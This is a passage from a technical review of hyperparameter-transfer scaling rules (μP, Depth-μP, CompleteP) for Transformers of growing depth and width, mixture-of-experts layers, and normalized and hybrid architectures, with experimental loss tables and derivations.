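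With α = 1/2, the update Δ shrinks like 1/√L. If Δ is 0.1 at 100 blocks, the Δ² term is 5 percent of the linear term, 2Δ. At 10,000 blocks, Δ is 0.01 and the share is 0.5 percent. With α = 1, Δ does not depend on depth, so the share stays at 5 percent. Any α below 1 therefore makes each block lazy as depth grows, meaning that it behaves more like a linear model in its own weights, even though the network as a whole can still learn features. Dey and colleagues call the rule with α = 1 CompleteP because it is the only one that avoids this laziness in every layer.

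The two groups agree on this calculation. *Tensor Programs VI* gives much the same reason for the trouble with deeper blocks, that their weights end up acting additively instead of multiplicatively. The groups disagree about whether it is worse to lose diversity between layers or nonlinearity within them. The order of the limits does not explain this disagreement, since both groups illustrate their arguments with networks that have one neuron per layer.

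Dey and colleagues compared the rules in Transformers with 2 to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate and the best starting weight size stable. At 20 tokens per parameter, the loss depended much less on the learning rate, but α = 1 still gave the lowest loss. The table shows their results for models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings:

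| Shape | μP without a depth rule | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

Setting α = 1 saved about 12 percent of the compute relative to μP in the shallower model and 34 percent in the deeper one. Setting α = 1/2 did worse than using no depth rule.

These results also bear on the best ratio of width to depth for a Transformer. Earlier comparisons favoured models about 100 times as wide as they are deep, but they did not adjust the settings for depth, which put deep models at a disadvantage. With α = 1, a model only 12 times as wide as deep stayed within 1 percent of the best loss, whereas under μP the ratio had to be at least 39.

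#### One condition for both rules

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* derives both rules from one set of requirements. For a block with two matrices W₁ and W₂ and an output multiplier c, the following three products must all have size 1/L:

c‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖,  c‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖,  c‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖.

The norm measures how much a matrix can enlarge the typical entry of a vector. Dividing the third product by the first shows that the norm of ΔW₁ must be of the same order as that of W₁, and dividing it by the second shows the same for ΔW₂ and W₂. So c‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ must also have size 1/L. Since μP starts both matrices with a norm of about 1, c must be proportional to 1/L, which is the rule with α = 1.

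A block with one matrix has no third product, so any multiplier up to order 1/√L is acceptable. Adding more matrices to a two-matrix block does not change the result. The derivation covers one step of a linear network, and extending it to real training depends on more assumptions. It also requires the third product to matter, without proving that this improves learning. In experiments with GPT-2-style models, the rule with α = 1 transferred well as width and depth grew together, while SP and the rule with α = 1/2 often became unstable or failed to transfer.

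The success of α = 1/2 under MuonH is compatible with this, because the nonlinear share of a block's change falls only by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, between the 8 and 24 blocks tested there. It falls 8-fold between the 2 and 128 layers that Dey and colleagues tested, so they had a much better chance of seeing the problem. Shigida and colleagues mention another group that found transfer with both values, and they regard only α = 1 as uncontested.

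Fixed-depth μP gives the wrong limit for a model that gets deeper. Depth-μP gives the right limit for blocks with one weight matrix, but probably the wrong one for very deep Transformers. Under CompleteP, predictions from a joint limit in width and depth have held up well over the depths tested, although CompleteP's theory also assumes a fixed amount of training data.

### More experts

A mixture-of-experts layer can grow in its number of experts, M, in the inner width of each expert, m, or in both. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Vankadara, Haas and colleagues, 2026) derives μP for three ways of growing the layer. In two of them, the number of experts active for each token grows in proportion to M.

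| What grows with the model's width n | Result under μP | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inner width m | Learning rate transfers | Start the router's weights at zero (little effect) |
| Number of experts M | Transfer often fails | Multiply the starting variance of the experts' output weights by M |
| Both m and M | Transfer often fails | Give all experts the same starting weights |

The failures occur because the layer's output is an average over its active experts, weighted by the router. Averaging preserves any direction the experts' contributions share, but if their directions are random, the average shrinks like 1/√M.

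Under μP, the contribution from updates to the experts' output weights does not vanish, because all the experts receive the same error signal. The contribution from the random starting weights shrinks. A third contribution comes from the starting output weights acting on changed activations inside the experts, and its scaling exponent depends on how the experts grow.

To see why, let u be the error direction that all the experts share, and let W be one expert's starting output matrix. The error reaches the expert's inner layer through W, and the resulting change in that layer affects the output through W again, so the change in the output is proportional to WWᵀu. A narrow expert can respond only in m random directions out of n, so the cosine of the angle between its contribution and u is small, about √(m/n).

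| Width n and number of experts M | Inner width m | Part along the shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 6,400 | 16 | 0.05 |
| 6,400 | 64 | 0.10 |

The same quantity has an exponent of −1/2 if the experts' inner width stays fixed and 0 if it grows with the model's width, so the exponent for adding experts depends on what else grows.

Vankadara and colleagues saw the consequences in small networks with one mixture-of-experts layer, trained on 100 TinyImageNet classes. Under μP, as the networks grew, the best learning rate often rose until it reached the stability limit, and performance often got worse. With narrow experts and SGD, the third part was still shrinking with width after 1,000 updates. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, because they tried at least 15,625 combinations of settings at width 128 for each rule and way of growing the network.

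For experts of fixed inner width, the main correction is to use larger starting weights, which increase each expert's contribution by √M and offset the reduction from averaging. If the experts also widen, larger starting weights would make the gradients diverge, so the main correction is to give all experts the same starting weights. Their identical contributions do not cancel in an average, and the router can make the experts different during training. With these corrections, the best learning rate stayed stable and larger models performed better. Vankadara and colleagues confirmed this in Transformers with up to 2.5 billion parameters.

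Adding experts does not always change the best learning rate. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, the best rate stayed between 0.012 and 0.014 as the number of active experts rose from 2 to 64 and each expert became narrower. The model's width was fixed, so this experiment did not test the joint growth that caused μP to fail, but it did involve the same averaging effect. The average of 16 equally weighted, unrelated experts' outputs is only a quarter as large as one expert's output. Replacing the router's weights with their square roots (1/4 instead of 1/16) restores the output to its original size. This lowered the loss for every number of active experts but hardly changed the best learning rate.

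μP has a well-defined infinite limit in all three cases, so the trouble is not that a limit fails to exist. Its requirements, which are enough for ordinary networks, lead to the wrong limit once the number of experts grows. The revised requirements reduce to μP's when there are no experts. The evidence for them does not cover models whose share of active experts keeps shrinking, and the derivation of their limits is not a formal proof.

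### Normalized and hybrid architectures

Normalized Transformers show that architecture can change which scaling rules are necessary. Shigida and colleagues found that the best learning rate of the original nGPT shifted with width and with the number of training tokens, but hardly with depth between 8 and 128 layers. Each block in nGPT moves the hidden vector part of the way towards the block's output, by a trainable step size that starts at 0.05 at every depth. By the end of training, the average step size was roughly proportional to 1/√L, so the network had learned a depth correction. When Shigida and colleagues used smaller initial steps in deeper models and also applied Depth-μP's reduction of the hidden learning rate, the best base rate rose with depth, so the reduction was unnecessary.

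Their revised nGPT starts the steps at a size proportional to 1/L and uses their exponents of −3/4 for width and −1/3 for tokens. They tested these rules in models whose layers and attention heads increased in equal numbers, at 20 tokens per parameter. The best base learning rate stayed the same across model sizes, whereas the original nGPT's changed.

A limit with a fixed number of steps was again the wrong one for modeling growth in training length. μP's assumption of full alignment as width grows was inaccurate over long runs, although its learning rates still transferred fairly well. The standard rule for depth described this architecture poorly because the step sizes were trainable.

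Hybrid models combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. The spectral condition for μP reportedly fails for Mamba, a pure state-space model, so a hybrid may need separate rules for its two kinds of layer. Using μP's ordinary rules throughout would apply the wrong limit to the state-space layers, even if they suit the rest of the network.
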